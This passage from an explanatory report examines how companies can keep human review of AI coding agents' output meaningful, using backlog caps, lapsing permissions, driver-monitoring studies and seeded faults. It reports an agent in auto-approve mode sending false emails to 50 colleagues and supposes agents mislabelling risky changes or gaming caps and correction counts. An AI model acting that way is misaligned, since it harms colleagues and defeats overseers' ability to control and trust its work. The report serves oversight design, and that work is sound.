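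Long waits also create more work. Begeman describes authors who start another change while the first one waits, which sends more work to the same reviewers. The waiting change also goes out of date and may need a second review. Begeman gives no measurements for this loop, but it would explain why a team can go from coping to permanent crisis within weeks when nothing about the team has changed.

### Counting work instead of items

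A cap on the number of changes is easy to defeat by making the changes bigger. If the agents combine every three changes into one, the cap of 200 allows as much work as 600 changes did before. Each review then takes 36 minutes instead of 12, so the two reviewers finish about 27 a day, and a change at the end of a full queue waits seven and a half days. This can happen without anyone intending it because, as Begeman points out, an author who expects a three-day wait for a change of any size has little reason to send three small ones.

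Very large changes may also be impossible to review properly. *When AI writes the code, who reviews it?* (Boonstra, 2026) describes a dashboard rewrite at Google that was too large for any one reviewer to grasp. Splitting it up afterwards did not help much. The first part could not merge without the second, which needed the third, which was waiting for a reviewer in another time zone. By the end of the week, the main code was broken and nobody could test the feature as a whole. Authors have to divide the work into sensible parts before they write it.

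One answer is to measure the backlog in review time. At 12 minutes a change, 200 changes amount to 2,400 minutes, and combining them does not create any more room under a cap of 2,400 minutes. Naito describes how such a backlog develops with the equation:

Q(next) = max(0, Q + A − K)

Q is the review time the backlog needs, A is the time newly admitted work needs, and K is the time reviewers have in each period. Limiting K protects reviewers from overload, but if A exceeds K on average, Q grows indefinitely. Only limiting what enters can prevent that. Naito also shows that if demand for review grows at a compound rate and K stays the same, the share of demand admitted has to shrink at that rate. A company whose agents could double their output every eight months would have to refuse a growing proportion of it or find more review time.

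The company has to estimate how long a change will take to review before anybody has read it. Naito proposes a score that uses only things a program can count. For code, these might be the number of lines, files and functions that a change touches. The program divides each count by the median for past changes to get a ratio x, and then multiplies the ratios together:

S = max(1, x₁)^w₁ × max(1, x₂)^w₂ × …

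The weights w come from comparing past counts with recorded review times. The minimum of 1 stops a low count from cancelling out a high one. For example, a change might have ten times the usual number of lines but a fifth of the usual number of files and a fifth of the usual number of functions. If all the weights are 1, multiplying the plain ratios gives 10 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.4, so this large change would score lower than a typical one. The minimum raises each 0.2 to 1, which makes the score 10.

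Naito combines several counts because people adapt to a limit on any single one. After the European Patent Office introduced fees for extra claims in 2008, applicants filed fewer claims but kept the same breadth of protection. Patent specifications have grown longer for two decades where applicants pay for claims but effectively not for length. Agents can adapt much faster, since rewriting a change to fit a size limit is a routine task for a language model.

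Any such score will be crude. Begeman notes that a reviewer may get through 900 lines containing one decision faster than 200 lines containing five, and Naito says nobody has yet validated a combined score against actual review times in patents, courts or publishing. The company can correct for errors by recording how long reviews take and applying K to those times. Naito suggests choosing K by plotting reviewers' daily workload against their missed faults and later reversals, then staying below the workload at which mistakes begin to rise.

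Weights can also reflect risk. Begeman would merge routine updates and generated documentation automatically, give low-risk changes a light review and reserve full review for anything that affects money, logins or data. Under a cap of 200 points, the company could count five points for a payment change and one for an ordinary change, so 40 unread payment changes alone would stop the pipeline. The agents must not choose the category, because they might label a payment change as documentation.

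A cap that counts items also encourages reviewers to read the shortest changes first, because that frees up room fastest. The 200 places then gradually fill with the longest and hardest changes. Begeman recommends taking valuable changes that are quick to clear before slow ones of little value. That makes sense for changes that customers are still waiting for, but less so for changes that are already live, where the ones people avoid reading may carry the most risk. The limit on age also helps with this, because it forces reviewers to reach the difficult changes eventually.

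Large companies may also need separate caps for separate teams. Begeman estimates that a reviewer who knows a part of the code can clear a change in 20 minutes, while someone unfamiliar with it needs half a day and catches less. Under one company-wide cap, a single team's unreviewed changes could stop everyone's releases, and the people with free time would not know the code well enough to clear those changes.

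### Permissions that lapse one at a time

Expiring permissions limit a pipeline by time instead of quantity. The agents' credential for the live servers expires on a set date, and only a completed review produces a new one. Nobody has to notice a missing review or order the agents to stop. If the software that tracks reviews crashes, the credential still expires, whereas a system that revokes permissions after detecting a missed review would leave them in place.

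The company can divide the agents' powers so that they lapse in steps. In the table, reviewers are supposed to read a random sample of each day's changes by the end of the next day.

| How overdue the review is | What the agents may do | Releases per day |
|---|---|---|
| Not overdue | Release any change | 120 |
| 1 day | Release changes that do not affect payments, at half pace | 60 |
| 3 days | Prepare changes but release none | 0 |
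| 7 days | Read the code | 0 |

The first loss has to be large enough for people to notice. If the agents lost only the power to release payment changes, output would fall by about ten changes a day, which is well within its normal variation. Halving the pace makes the lapse in review obvious while leaving enough capacity for urgent repairs.

In the four days between the three-day and seven-day steps, the agents could prepare another 480 changes, which would take the two reviewers six days to read. The company should either make the agents read-only sooner or combine the permissions with a backlog cap.

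### What drivers do with warnings and lockouts

Cars with partial automation withdraw functions in a similar series of steps, and researchers have studied how drivers respond. The car keeps its lane and speed, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. A driver who stops watching is much like a reviewer who stops reading, because the car drives just as smoothly until something goes wrong.

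International rules for these systems took effect in September 2024. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe, sets a latest time for each response when a driver looks away at more than 10 km/h:

| Time since the driver looked away, at most | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds | Asks the driver to look at the road |
| 8 seconds | Repeats the request more strongly, with sound or vibration |
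| 13 seconds | Tells the driver to take control immediately |
| 18 seconds | Begins bringing itself to a safe stop |

A manufacturer may skip steps or start with a stronger one. If a driver's inattention triggers the final response more than once, the system must stay off until the car is next started. Drivers who take their hands off the wheel get a separate series of warnings. An amendment proposed in April 2026 would let cars withhold those warnings on highway-like roads at up to 130 km/h, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026), which tracks vehicle regulations.

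UNECE acknowledges that these driver-monitoring systems detect physical signs of disengagement but cannot directly assess whether a driver is mentally engaged. Software that records reviews likewise cannot directly assess whether a reviewer is mentally engaged.

Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied what happens as drivers get used to a car's attention warnings. They gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. Autopilot judged attention by whether the driver applied a slight turning force to the steering wheel. If it detected none, the car displayed a message and a flashing light, then sounded tones, and finally slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

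The participants drove 12,161 miles with Autopilot on and triggered 3,858 alerts, 98% of which ended at the first stage. Between the first week and the fourth, escalated alerts fell by 64%, from 4.2 to 1.5 per 1,000 miles, while first-stage alerts rose by 26%, from 262 to 331. Drivers had learned to respond before alerts escalated, and also how long they could stop paying attention.

Cameras inside the cars recorded drivers' behavior around the first-stage alerts. Between the first and fourth weeks, the share of that time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel rose by 33 percentage points, and the share they spent looking away from the road rose by nine points. They also took their hands off again about a second sooner after an alert ended. In 126 cases, drivers stopped the alert with a knee or another body part.

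The steering sensor also failed to detect hands that were on the wheel. In 52% of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver had at least one hand on the wheel before the alert. Even attentive drivers therefore had to keep nudging the wheel for the sensor to detect their hands, which probably helped turn the nudge into a habit.

Four drivers had all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12. Lockouts fell from nine in the first week to one in the fourth, and Mueller and colleagues conclude that lockouts deter prolonged misuse. This is plausible, but it depends heavily on one driver, and the study had no comparison group driving without lockouts. The researchers also could not assess how the changes in behaviour affected overall safety.

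A second study found little sign that better reminders solved the problem. *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American non-profit, describes 29 people who each drove a Volvo S90 for four weeks. Software updates during the study divided them into three groups. All three ate, groomed themselves or used electronics more often with the automation on than when driving unassisted. The first two groups became more distracted in the second half of the month. The third group, which had updated attention reminders, was distracted more than 30% of the time throughout.

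*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* reports that the third group was more distracted from the start than the researchers had expected. They had also begun recruiting people who drove a lot on highways, so the difference may have come from the drivers and not the reminders. IIHS quotes lead researcher Ian Reagan as saying the team could not attribute the differences to the software.

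### The Tesla recall

*Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), covers 956 crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had allegedly been in use. In 211 of them, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path, and 13 of those crashes were fatal. In 59 of the 109 crashes with enough data to measure it, an attentive driver could have seen the hazard for at least five seconds before impact. Yet the drivers had met Tesla's requirements for showing they were engaged.

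NHTSA concluded that Autopilot combined weak safeguards on its use with a high degree of control over the car, which encouraged drivers to trust it. A company that gives its agents wide powers should likewise require stronger evidence of human review before renewing those powers.

Tesla recalled about two million vehicles in December 2023 for a software update that enlarged the warnings and made the attention checks stricter in some situations. The update also added a longer lockout, as NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) explains. A driver now loses Autopilot for a week after three or five forced disengagements, depending on whether a cabin camera is available. Ignoring many small warnings can count towards the suspension, so a driver who always responds at the last moment may still lose access.

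NHTSA reopened the matter in April 2024. Its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) cites 20 crashes in updated cars and the agency's own tests. With the cabin camera covered, testers found that the update made no difference to when the warnings began. Another part of the remedy, meant to make it more obvious that automatic steering had switched off, was optional on cars already on the road. Drivers could turn it on and off from a menu, even while driving.

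Twenty crashes do not show that the update failed, because calculating a crash rate requires the distance driven, which NHTSA was still requesting from Tesla. These findings also do not isolate the effect of the week-long suspension. The update did reach nearly all the cars, 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 by January 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

### How agents should regain their powers

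Drivers learned to do whatever reset the warnings. If one click renews an agent's permission, reviewers will learn to click without reviewing anything. Renewal should require them to finish a specified piece of review, such as the sample of 60 changes in the earlier example.

The rule should also account for repeated near misses. If a permission lasts five days and reviewers always rush through the work on the fifth afternoon, they never lose anything, like the Tesla drivers who responded at the first stage. UNECE requires carmakers to address a series of short glances away from the road, for example by making the driver look back for longer before the system classes them as attentive. The company could similarly shorten the permission from five days to three after two last-minute renewals, and restore the longer period after a month of prompt reviews.

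After a lapse in review, agents should regain their powers in the reverse of the order they lost them. In the company's four-step scheme, read-only agents could start preparing changes once reviewers had finished the oldest overdue sample, and release changes at half pace after the next. They would return to full pace when nothing was overdue. If one review session restored everything, letting the work pile up for a week would have little consequence. But each step should take hours, not weeks, or managers will look for a way to turn the scheme off.

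Agents should not lose powers when a reviewer intervenes in an ordinary way. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged*, an IIHS article, reports a survey of 1,260 owners of partially automated cars. Owners whose cars let them steer without switching the system off were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep driving hands-free in situations that most people would find unnerving. Alexandra Mueller, the lead author, suggests that people may avoid steering if they then have to reactivate the system each time. The survey records only what people say they would do, and other differences between the cars may matter, but her explanation makes sense for review too. If questioning one change suspends every agent until someone fills in a form, reviewers will ask fewer questions.

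### Making the pipeline depend on its reviewers

A company can also have reviewers supply something the pipeline needs, so that the pipeline loses it when they stop reviewing. Reviewers might choose the agents' next tasks, label examples for a model that sorts customer requests, or write corrections that the agents use in later work.

When people stop supplying tasks or labels, the effect depends on whether the pipeline uses them up. Agents that are allowed to work only on tasks from a reviewer's list will run out of tasks and stop. But a model that sorts customer requests will keep using last month's labels after people stop adding new ones. It will make more mistakes as customers ask about new products, but it will still process as many requests a day.

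Corrections are especially misleading because they reflect only the errors that reviewers find, as Naito notes of institutional feedback. In the earlier example, the reviewers find two of the six faults made each day and send two corrections. One reviewer then leaves, and without enough corrections the fault rate rises from 5% to 8% over three months, so the agents make 9.6 faulty changes a day. The remaining reviewer reads 40 changes a day, of which 3.2 are faulty, and still finds half of those. Corrections therefore fall by a fifth, to 1.6 a day, even though faults have risen by 60%.

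The figures are hypothetical, but the problem is general. Managers who judge the agents by how often people correct them would think the agents had improved. Any automatic process that adjusts the agents to attract fewer corrections would also register an improvement. The company would need a measure of quality that does not depend on the number of corrections.

Dependence works better as a forcing function when the pipeline uses up what reviewers provide. The company could give its agents 200 tokens and require one for every release, with each completed review returning a token. This behaves exactly like a backlog cap of 200. The company could also set an expiry date on labels, so that the model stops handling a type of request when too few labels for that type are recent.

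Agents also stop depending on reviewers if software can supply what the reviewers did. Begeman wants an AI system to estimate what each waiting change is worth and sort the queue accordingly, because people are poor at judging this. When the management writer Donald Reinertsen asks members of one team what a delay to their project would cost, their answers commonly differ by a factor of 50. Such a system could save reviewers a lot of time. But if it also chose the agents' next tasks, the agents would no longer run out of work when the reviewers left.

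### Should people be the brake?

Some engineers who use coding agents object to making a pipeline wait for people, because it can then go only as fast as its reviewers, who spend much of their time catching mistakes that a machine could have caught. These engineers want automated tests, type checks (which reject the wrong kind of data) and reviews by other agents to reject faulty work first. The agent would have to fix each problem before continuing, and a person would see only the finished change.

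Boonstra describes a partial move in this direction at Google, where the team requires tests for AI-written code and attaches an AI-generated summary of the risks to each change. Reviewers can also approve a change on condition that its tests pass, which avoids 12-hour delays between time zones, though that approval should lapse if the agent later rewrites the change. If measures like these cut the average review in the running example from 12 minutes to eight, the two reviewers could read all 120 changes a day and the backlog would stop growing, which could help more than any refinement of the cap.

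Automated checks also miss things that nobody thought to test. Boonstra once asked an agent running in a mode that automatically approved its actions to create a button. The agent clicked the new button, connected to an old email agent that had no safeguards, and sent false emails to 50 colleagues. Boonstra responded partly by adding another automated control, which checks permissions before an agent can use any tool.

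Naito's more basic objection is that somebody has to verify a probabilistic checker too. Naito makes an exception for work that a machine can check conclusively. For everything else, tests can block faulty work, but they pass just as readily when nobody has read a change for a month. The company can use tests to reject as much bad work as possible, but it still needs a cap or an expiring permission to reveal that people have stopped reviewing.

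The right size for the backlog is also disputed. Begeman argues against aiming for zero unreviewed changes, because an empty queue means the company has paid for too much review capacity. The best size is the one at which adding capacity would cost as much as the delay it would remove.

A very low cap can waste reviewers' time as well. Suppose the company's agents work around the clock and make five changes an hour, while its reviewers read ten an hour for eight hours a day. With a cap of 20, the reviewers would clear the overnight backlog by the middle of the day and then have to wait for the agents, so they would read 60 changes a day instead of 80. The cap has to be at least 40 to keep them busy all day.

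Begeman writes about changes that wait for review before they merge, where a queue mainly causes delay. An unread change that is already live can also do harm, so the best number of unread live changes is lower. For irreversible actions the best number is zero, so they belong behind a release gate.

Begeman's most unpopular recommendation is probably to produce less. Agents can generate a cosmetic rewrite with almost no effort, but a reviewer still has to read it, which may delay a valuable repair. A cap on output makes that burden visible to the people who assign the work. If agents can make 120 changes a day and reviewers can read only 80, somebody has to decide which 40 aren't worth making.

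## How can skipped or careless review be measured?

Gates, caps and expiring permissions all rely on a record of completed reviews. That record looks the same whether a reviewer approves 80 changes in ten minutes or spends all day on them. A company therefore needs separate measures of whether people reviewed the output and whether they would have noticed anything wrong with it.

### Whether review took place

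The table applies four measures to the running example after 30 days, with 120 changes released and 80 reviewed each day.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Value after 30 days | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review coverage | Changes reviewed, divided by changes released | 67% | Which changes nobody read |
| Backlog | Changes released but not yet reviewed | 1,200 | How long they have waited, and how risky they are |
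| Age of the oldest unreviewed change | Time since its release | 10 days if reviewers start with the oldest, 30 if they start with the newest | How many others are waiting |
| Time to visible loss | Time from the last completed review until output or permissions measurably fall | None, because output never falls | Whether the reviews were any good |

Coverage is the easiest measure to misread. Ten of the company's daily changes affect payments. If reviewers skip all ten because they are hard to follow, overall coverage is still 67%, even though it is zero for payment changes. The company should calculate coverage separately for each kind of change and leave out the last few days' releases, which reviewers have had little time to read.

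An average can hide large differences between coding agents. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests written by coding agents and found signs of human involvement in 15.4% of them. The share was 59.2% for GitHub's Copilot but 0.6% (one of 167) for OpenAI's Codex. The study counted only reviewer edits and feedback that led to a revision, so it would miss a reviewer who read a change carefully and merged it as it was.

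The average age of waiting changes can also hide a neglected one. Suppose 200 changes are waiting for review. 199 of them have waited one day on average, and the other, which alters how the company pays refunds, has been live and unread for 90 days. The average age is 1.4 days, compared with 1.0 without the refund change, and nobody would look into a difference that small. The average time taken by completed reviews would be even worse, because it leaves out changes that nobody has reviewed. Of these figures, only the age of the oldest change would alert anyone.

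The company also has to decide what counts as a review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. Of these, 61% had no recorded review, 23% had been reviewed only by AI agents, and 16% had some human participation, though some of it was slight. Of the human comments, 28% were instructions to an agent and 7% were commands to other automated tools. The rest ranged from detailed criticism to "lgtm" (looks good to me).

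In projects where the researchers could compare both kinds of author, people took part in reviewing 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of those by humans. The low overall figure of 16% therefore seems to come mostly from projects that record little review of anything, rather than from people neglecting agents' work in particular.

Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, tracked merged pull requests over time and found that the share of agents' pull requests merged without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, roughly the rate for human authors. But for 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the work was the developer who started the agent. The figure for human-written pull requests was 21.5%. Whether agents' work gets more or less independent review than people's depends on whether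 that developer counts as a reviewer or as the author. A company that wants a second person to check the work should count the developer as the author.

A missing review record doesn't prove that nobody looked, since a developer may have read the code on their own machine before merging it. The company should still treat the change as unreviewed, because the pipeline can act only on what is recorded.

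### Timing the loss with a drill

Time to visible loss can be measured only after review stops, so a company that wants to know it in advance has to stop reviewing on purpose. It can do this on a test copy of the pipeline that has the same gates, caps and permissions but no connection to customers. The company feeds old changes into the copy at the normal rate, leaves them all unreviewed, and times how long releases take to fall below their usual range of 100 to 140 a day.

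Somebody should write down the expected result first. With a backlog cap of 200 and 80 unreviewed changes at the start, the copy has room for 120 more, so releases should stop after one day. If the copy is still releasing on the third day, some setting is not what people believed. Perhaps an automated job's approvals count as human ones, or a check that never ran appears as a pass.

The company can then repeat the drill with one reviewer still working, or with the software that tracks reviews switched off. It can move the copy's clock forward to test permissions that take a week to lapse. It should also try approving everything in bulk. The copy will run at full pace indefinitely, because an empty approval satisfies all four measures just as a real one does. Finally, the company should time how long the pipeline takes to restart once reviewers return.

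A test copy of the pipeline shows when output falls but not when anybody notices, because nobody depends on the copy. To measure how long people take to notice, reviewers of the live pipeline would have to stop for a day or two while one person who knows about the test waits to see who asks what is wrong. This would be reckless without the cap, which limits how much unread work can go live in the meantime.

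### Planting known faults

A seeded error is a known fault placed among real items to test whether reviewers find it. The catch rate is the share of seeded errors they find. Unlike the measures above, it falls when reviewers approve changes without reading them.

Planted faults have to look like ones the agents would make. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose*, Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues (2026) produced faults automatically for a programming course at the University of Auckland. Whenever a language model wrote correct code for a student, it then wrote five faulty variants. The system showed the student the first variant that compiled but failed hidden tests, or the correct code if no variant did. In one variant, a loop for sorting a list started from the wrong position.

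In a company, a seeded fault must also pass the ordinary automated tests, which would otherwise reject it before a reviewer saw it. It must then fail an extra test that only the people who run the seeding have.

Even then, seeded faults may differ from natural ones. The 917 students more often repaired planted faults by editing the code directly, and more often succeeded on their next attempt. When the faults arose from their own requests, they more often rewrote the request. Pădurean and colleagues take this as a sign that the planted versions were near misses with one local mistake. A reviewer who is good at spotting a wrong loop might still miss a change that solves the wrong problem. A more representative set would use faults that once reached the company's customers, rebuilt inside new changes.

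The faults must also never go live. The safest way to ensure this is to alter only what the reviewer sees. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that did this, so approving a dangerous command could not run it. For code, the review screen can show a copy of a real change with a fault added, and the release system never receives that copy. Once the reviewer has decided, the screen reveals the fault. A reviewer who caught it then confirms the unaltered change. If the reviewer missed it, someone else reads the unaltered change from the start. The system has to hold back the reviewer's comments until the fault is revealed, or an agent may try to repair a fault that isn't in its code.

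Reviewers should know that the company plants faults, but they should not be able to tell from the screen which changes contain one. A change with a planted fault needs the same kind of author name, description and arrival time as the changes around it, and software should place it at random in the queue.

Scoring requires more than counting rejections, because a reviewer who rejected every change would catch every seed. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* sets out the four possible outcomes for airport screening, and they carry over directly:

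| | Reviewer reports a fault | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| Change with a fault | Hit | Miss |
| Change without a fault | False alarm | Correct approval |

The company should report the false alarm rate next to the catch rate. It should also count a catch only if the reviewer identified the planted fault, since a reviewer who rejects the change over a variable's name has still missed the fault.

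### What 30 seeds can show

Reviewers who catch all 30 seeded faults may still have a miss rate above zero. If they miss a share m of faults, the chance of catching 30 in a row is (1 − m)³⁰. At a miss rate of 10%, that chance is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so a perfect score would be unlikely if the true rate were 10% or higher. Setting the chance to 5% gives m = 9.5%, so the company can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 10%.

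The rule of three puts the upper limit on the miss rate at about 3/n when reviewers miss none of n seeds, which here is 3/30. Showing that they miss fewer than 1% of faults would take about 300 seeds without a miss, or 75 working days at four seeds a day.

Now suppose they catch 12 of 30. The catch rate p is 40%, and the usual approximate 95% interval is:

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.40 ± 0.175

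The true catch rate could plausibly be from about 22% to 58%. Wilson's approximation, which is better for small samples, gives 25% to 58%. Catching 15 of the next 30 would therefore not be evidence that the reviewers had improved. Halving the width of the interval takes four times as many seeds. The simpler formula also fails at the extremes, where a perfect score would give an interval of zero width, so the first case needs the rule of three.

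Both calculations treat the seeds as a random sample of the faults that matter, and an unrepresentative sample can distort the results far more than a small one. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted faults in six short programming tasks. Participants fixed 75% of the faults in the easiest task and 8% in the hardest. The researchers had not noticed this difference in their pilot. If a company used mostly easy seeds in May and hard ones in June, its catch rate would fall sharply even if its reviewers worked in exactly the same way. It should set a fixed mix of fault types in advance and report each type separately.

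### Estimating the faults nobody found

Two reviewers can also estimate how many real faults they both missed, without any seeds. They read the same changes separately and compare lists. Suppose Ana finds 20 faults, Ben finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Ben found 10 of Ana's 20, which suggests that he finds about half of all faults. If his 15 are half, there are 30 in total:

N = (20 × 15)/10 = 30

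Together they found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different faults, so about five remain. Biologists estimate animal populations the same way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With numbers this small the estimate is rough, and a standard approximation puts the number of remaining faults anywhere from zero to about 11.

The method works only if Ana and Ben work independently, read the same version, recognise when they have described the same fault, and report no faults that aren't real. It also requires every fault to be equally easy to find, and this is usually the condition that fails. Suppose there are 100 faults, half as easy to find as the easiest task in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues and half as hard as the hardest. Each reviewer finds 41.5 on average (75% of the easy 50 and 8% of the hard 50). They have 28.4 in common,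 nearly all of them easy ones, so the estimated total is 41.5²/28.4, or about 61. Together they have found about 55, so they would conclude that about six remain, when the actual number is about 45.

The estimate also comes out too low if the reviewers talk to each other or rely on the same AI-written summary of the change, because their lists then overlap more than they should. If Ana concentrates on the database and Ben on the screens that customers see, the lists overlap too little and the estimate comes out too high. If the lists don't overlap at all, the formula divides by zero. False reports also raise the estimate, since two people rarely report the same nonexistent fault.

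The company's reviewers would also have to read a lot of code to get usable numbers. At a fault rate of 5%, 30 faults would be spread over about 600 changes, and at 12 minutes per change, each of the two reviewers would need 15 full working days to read them all. The estimate is better suited to an occasional audit, where its advantage is that it uses real faults. A high estimate of remaining faults deserves attention if the reviewers read the same code separately, but a low estimate is not good evidence that few faults remain.

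### How many faults people find in AI output

Dissanayake and colleagues ran the closest test so far of the kind of reviewing that an agent pipeline needs. They gave 36 people, mostly intermediate Python programmers, a coding agent that sometimes wrote faulty code that passed the visible tests. In the billing task, for instance, the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. The researchers warned participants in the instructions that the tests covered only basic functions.

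Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 attempts, or 39%. They did some checking beyond the compulsory tests in 65 attempts, but in 23 cases that checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In five others, participants produced output that exposed the fault but didn't recognise what it meant. Judged only by the number of checks people ran, most of these reviews would have looked diligent.

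Asking reviewers how confident they were would not have helped either. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at four or five out of five. Kaufman and Murali (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, found the same mismatch when 86 Python programmers judged AI-written assertions (statements of what should be true when the code runs). The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both.

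Time spent is somewhat more informative. Participants in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the fault and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Part of that gap must be time spent repairing the fault after finding it. Still, it is reasonable to flag an approval that arrives within seconds of a long change appearing on the screen.

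In *To Tab or Not to Tab*, Hutchison, Patel and colleagues (2026) planted wrong suggestions in a code-completion tool, such as one that counted down where the program needed to count up. Among 55 students, those who accepted more suggestions with a single keystroke also tended to accept more of the wrong ones (a correlation of 0.73, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Part of this correlation is automatic, because anyone who accepts nearly every suggestion will accept nearly all the planted errors too. Longer pauses before acting were only weakly associated with fewer failures.

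Some agents produce answers instead of code, and leave a transcript of the steps they took. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to judge answers from real runs of a web-browsing agent, using three summary formats. Participants spotted 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a list of citations, and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements. Each figure rests on about 23 judgements, and the tasks differed between formats, so the ranking is uncertain. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. The team then tested an improved display on 12 other people, who found errors faster but were no more accurate overall, and were more confident when they were wrong.

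These participants were students, volunteers or employees working on unfamiliar tasks. Professional reviewers who know their own code may do better. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the rate rose from 17% for beginners to 57% for the seven advanced programmers, while frequent use of AI agents made no difference. Even so, the running example's assumption that reviewers find half the faults in what they read seems about right, and possibly too high.

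### Fake threats in airport baggage

Airports have seeded errors into routine work for many years. Baggage screeners almost never see a real bomb, and people are worse at finding things that rarely appear. Many airports therefore use threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a passenger's bag. This gives screeners frequent practice and immediate feedback, and lets the airport measure each screener's catch rate.

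Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average catch rate of 88% at one European airport. They then had 51 of its officers rate a sample of 600 of the images. The officers judged 34% unrealistic, because the weapon seemed to pass through another object, lay at an odd angle, or sat where no attacker would put it, such as on top of a small purse. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the software had placed the weapon among loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when the weapon was in a bag.

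Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the catch rate probably overstates how many real threats officers would find. They still consider it useful for comparing officers, because those who do better on the projected images also do better in a separate certification test. The same applies to a software company's catch rate. A rate of 60% on seeds is closer to an upper limit on the rate for real faults than to an estimate of it, but a fall from 60% to 30% on the same mix of seeds means something has changed.

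The frequency of seeds also matters. In the running example, four of the 80 changes that reviewers read each day are faulty. Adding four seeds a day raises the faulty share from 5% to about 10%, which should make reviewers more alert. If the company ran seeds for only one month a year, the results would be weak evidence of how carefully reviewers work in the other eleven.

The measurements can also be missing or unreliable. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2016 that, in every year it examined, airports had failed to send results to the Transportation Security Administration's (TSA) national database as TSA policy required, because of incompatible software and the lack of automatic uploading. GAO also reported that the TSA had judged the pass rates to be unreliable in one of its programmes that used role players to try to carry prohibited items through checkpoints.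 A company running a seeding programme should apply the same rule as for a release gate and treat a missing weekly catch rate as a failure.

### Test items on Stack Overflow

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, relies on volunteers to review posts. Some reviewers approved everything regardless of quality, so the site began mixing in test items, which it calls audits. Meta Stack Exchange's *What is the purpose of this test?* explains how they work. Most are old posts whose quality is already known, such as deleted spam or an answer with many upvotes. To test people who review edits, the software inserts random words that look plausible at a glance but make no sense. Audits show a vote count of zero and an author who is anonymous or looks like a new user.

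Stack Overflow tells reviewers immediately whether they passed. Reviewers usually get only advice after a single failure, but repeated failures within a short time can get them suspended from reviewing for several days or longer. In *Why was I suspended from the Review Queues?*, Stack Overflow calls these suspensions temporary holds, not penalties. Only moderators and employees can see the full results, so there is no public catch rate to compare with the airport's 88%.

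Because software picks the audits, some have the wrong answer. A poor question may have collected upvotes from visitors who didn't know the site's rules, and a careful reviewer who rejects it fails the audit. The site lets people dispute such cases, and moderators can lift a suspension based on them. A company that plants faults in code has this problem less often, because it can run a test to confirm that each fault is real. But it will still need a way to handle a reviewer who rejects a change containing a planted fault for a different but valid reason.

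### Letting the catch rate slow the pipeline

Under EU rules, airport security officers whose catch rate on projected images falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they screen bags again, as Riz à Porta and colleagues describe. A similar rule for an automated pipeline would suspend the reviewer without restricting the pipeline. Unless the backlog were capped, this could backfire, because the agents would carry on at full pace with one fewer reviewer.

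The company could instead halve the agents' pace whenever reviewers catch nine or fewer of the last 30 seeds. At 60 changes a day, two reviewers would have 16 minutes for each change instead of 12, so the slowdown would help correct the problem as well as make it visible. The agents would return to full pace once reviewers had caught at least half of a new set of seeds, rather than after the reviewers had completed a training course.

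The threshold has to allow for chance. This table checks the rule once for every 30 seeds:

| True catch rate | Chance that the rule slows the pipeline |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2% |
| 30% | 59% |
| 20% | 94% |

A threshold of 11 would detect more real declines, but it would also slow the pipeline after one in ten checks when the reviewers were working as well as ever, and people would soon stop believing that a slowdown meant review had got worse.

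At four seeds a day, 30 seeds take seven and a half working days, which is a long wait if reviewers have stopped reading altogether. A second rule could slow the pipeline after eight misses in a row, which is two days' worth of seeds. Reviewers who catch half the seeds would trigger this rule by chance about once every 510 seeds, or roughly every six months.

The person who chooses the seeds should not also be responsible for the number of releases, because planting easier faults is the easiest way to keep the pipeline at full pace. The trigger also gives reviewers a strong reason to learn what seeds look like. Airport officers recognise some projected images by their artificial look, and Riz à Porta and colleagues warn that officers may start to search for those flaws instead of for weapons. On Stack Overflow, a reviewer can spot a seed by opening the original post and seeing its real votes.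 The view on Meta Stack Exchange is that this matters little, because anybody who investigates that far has already reviewed the post properly. That argument holds for people who would otherwise click without looking, but it fails for code if a reviewer can find the seeds with a script that compares each change on the screen with the one in the repository.

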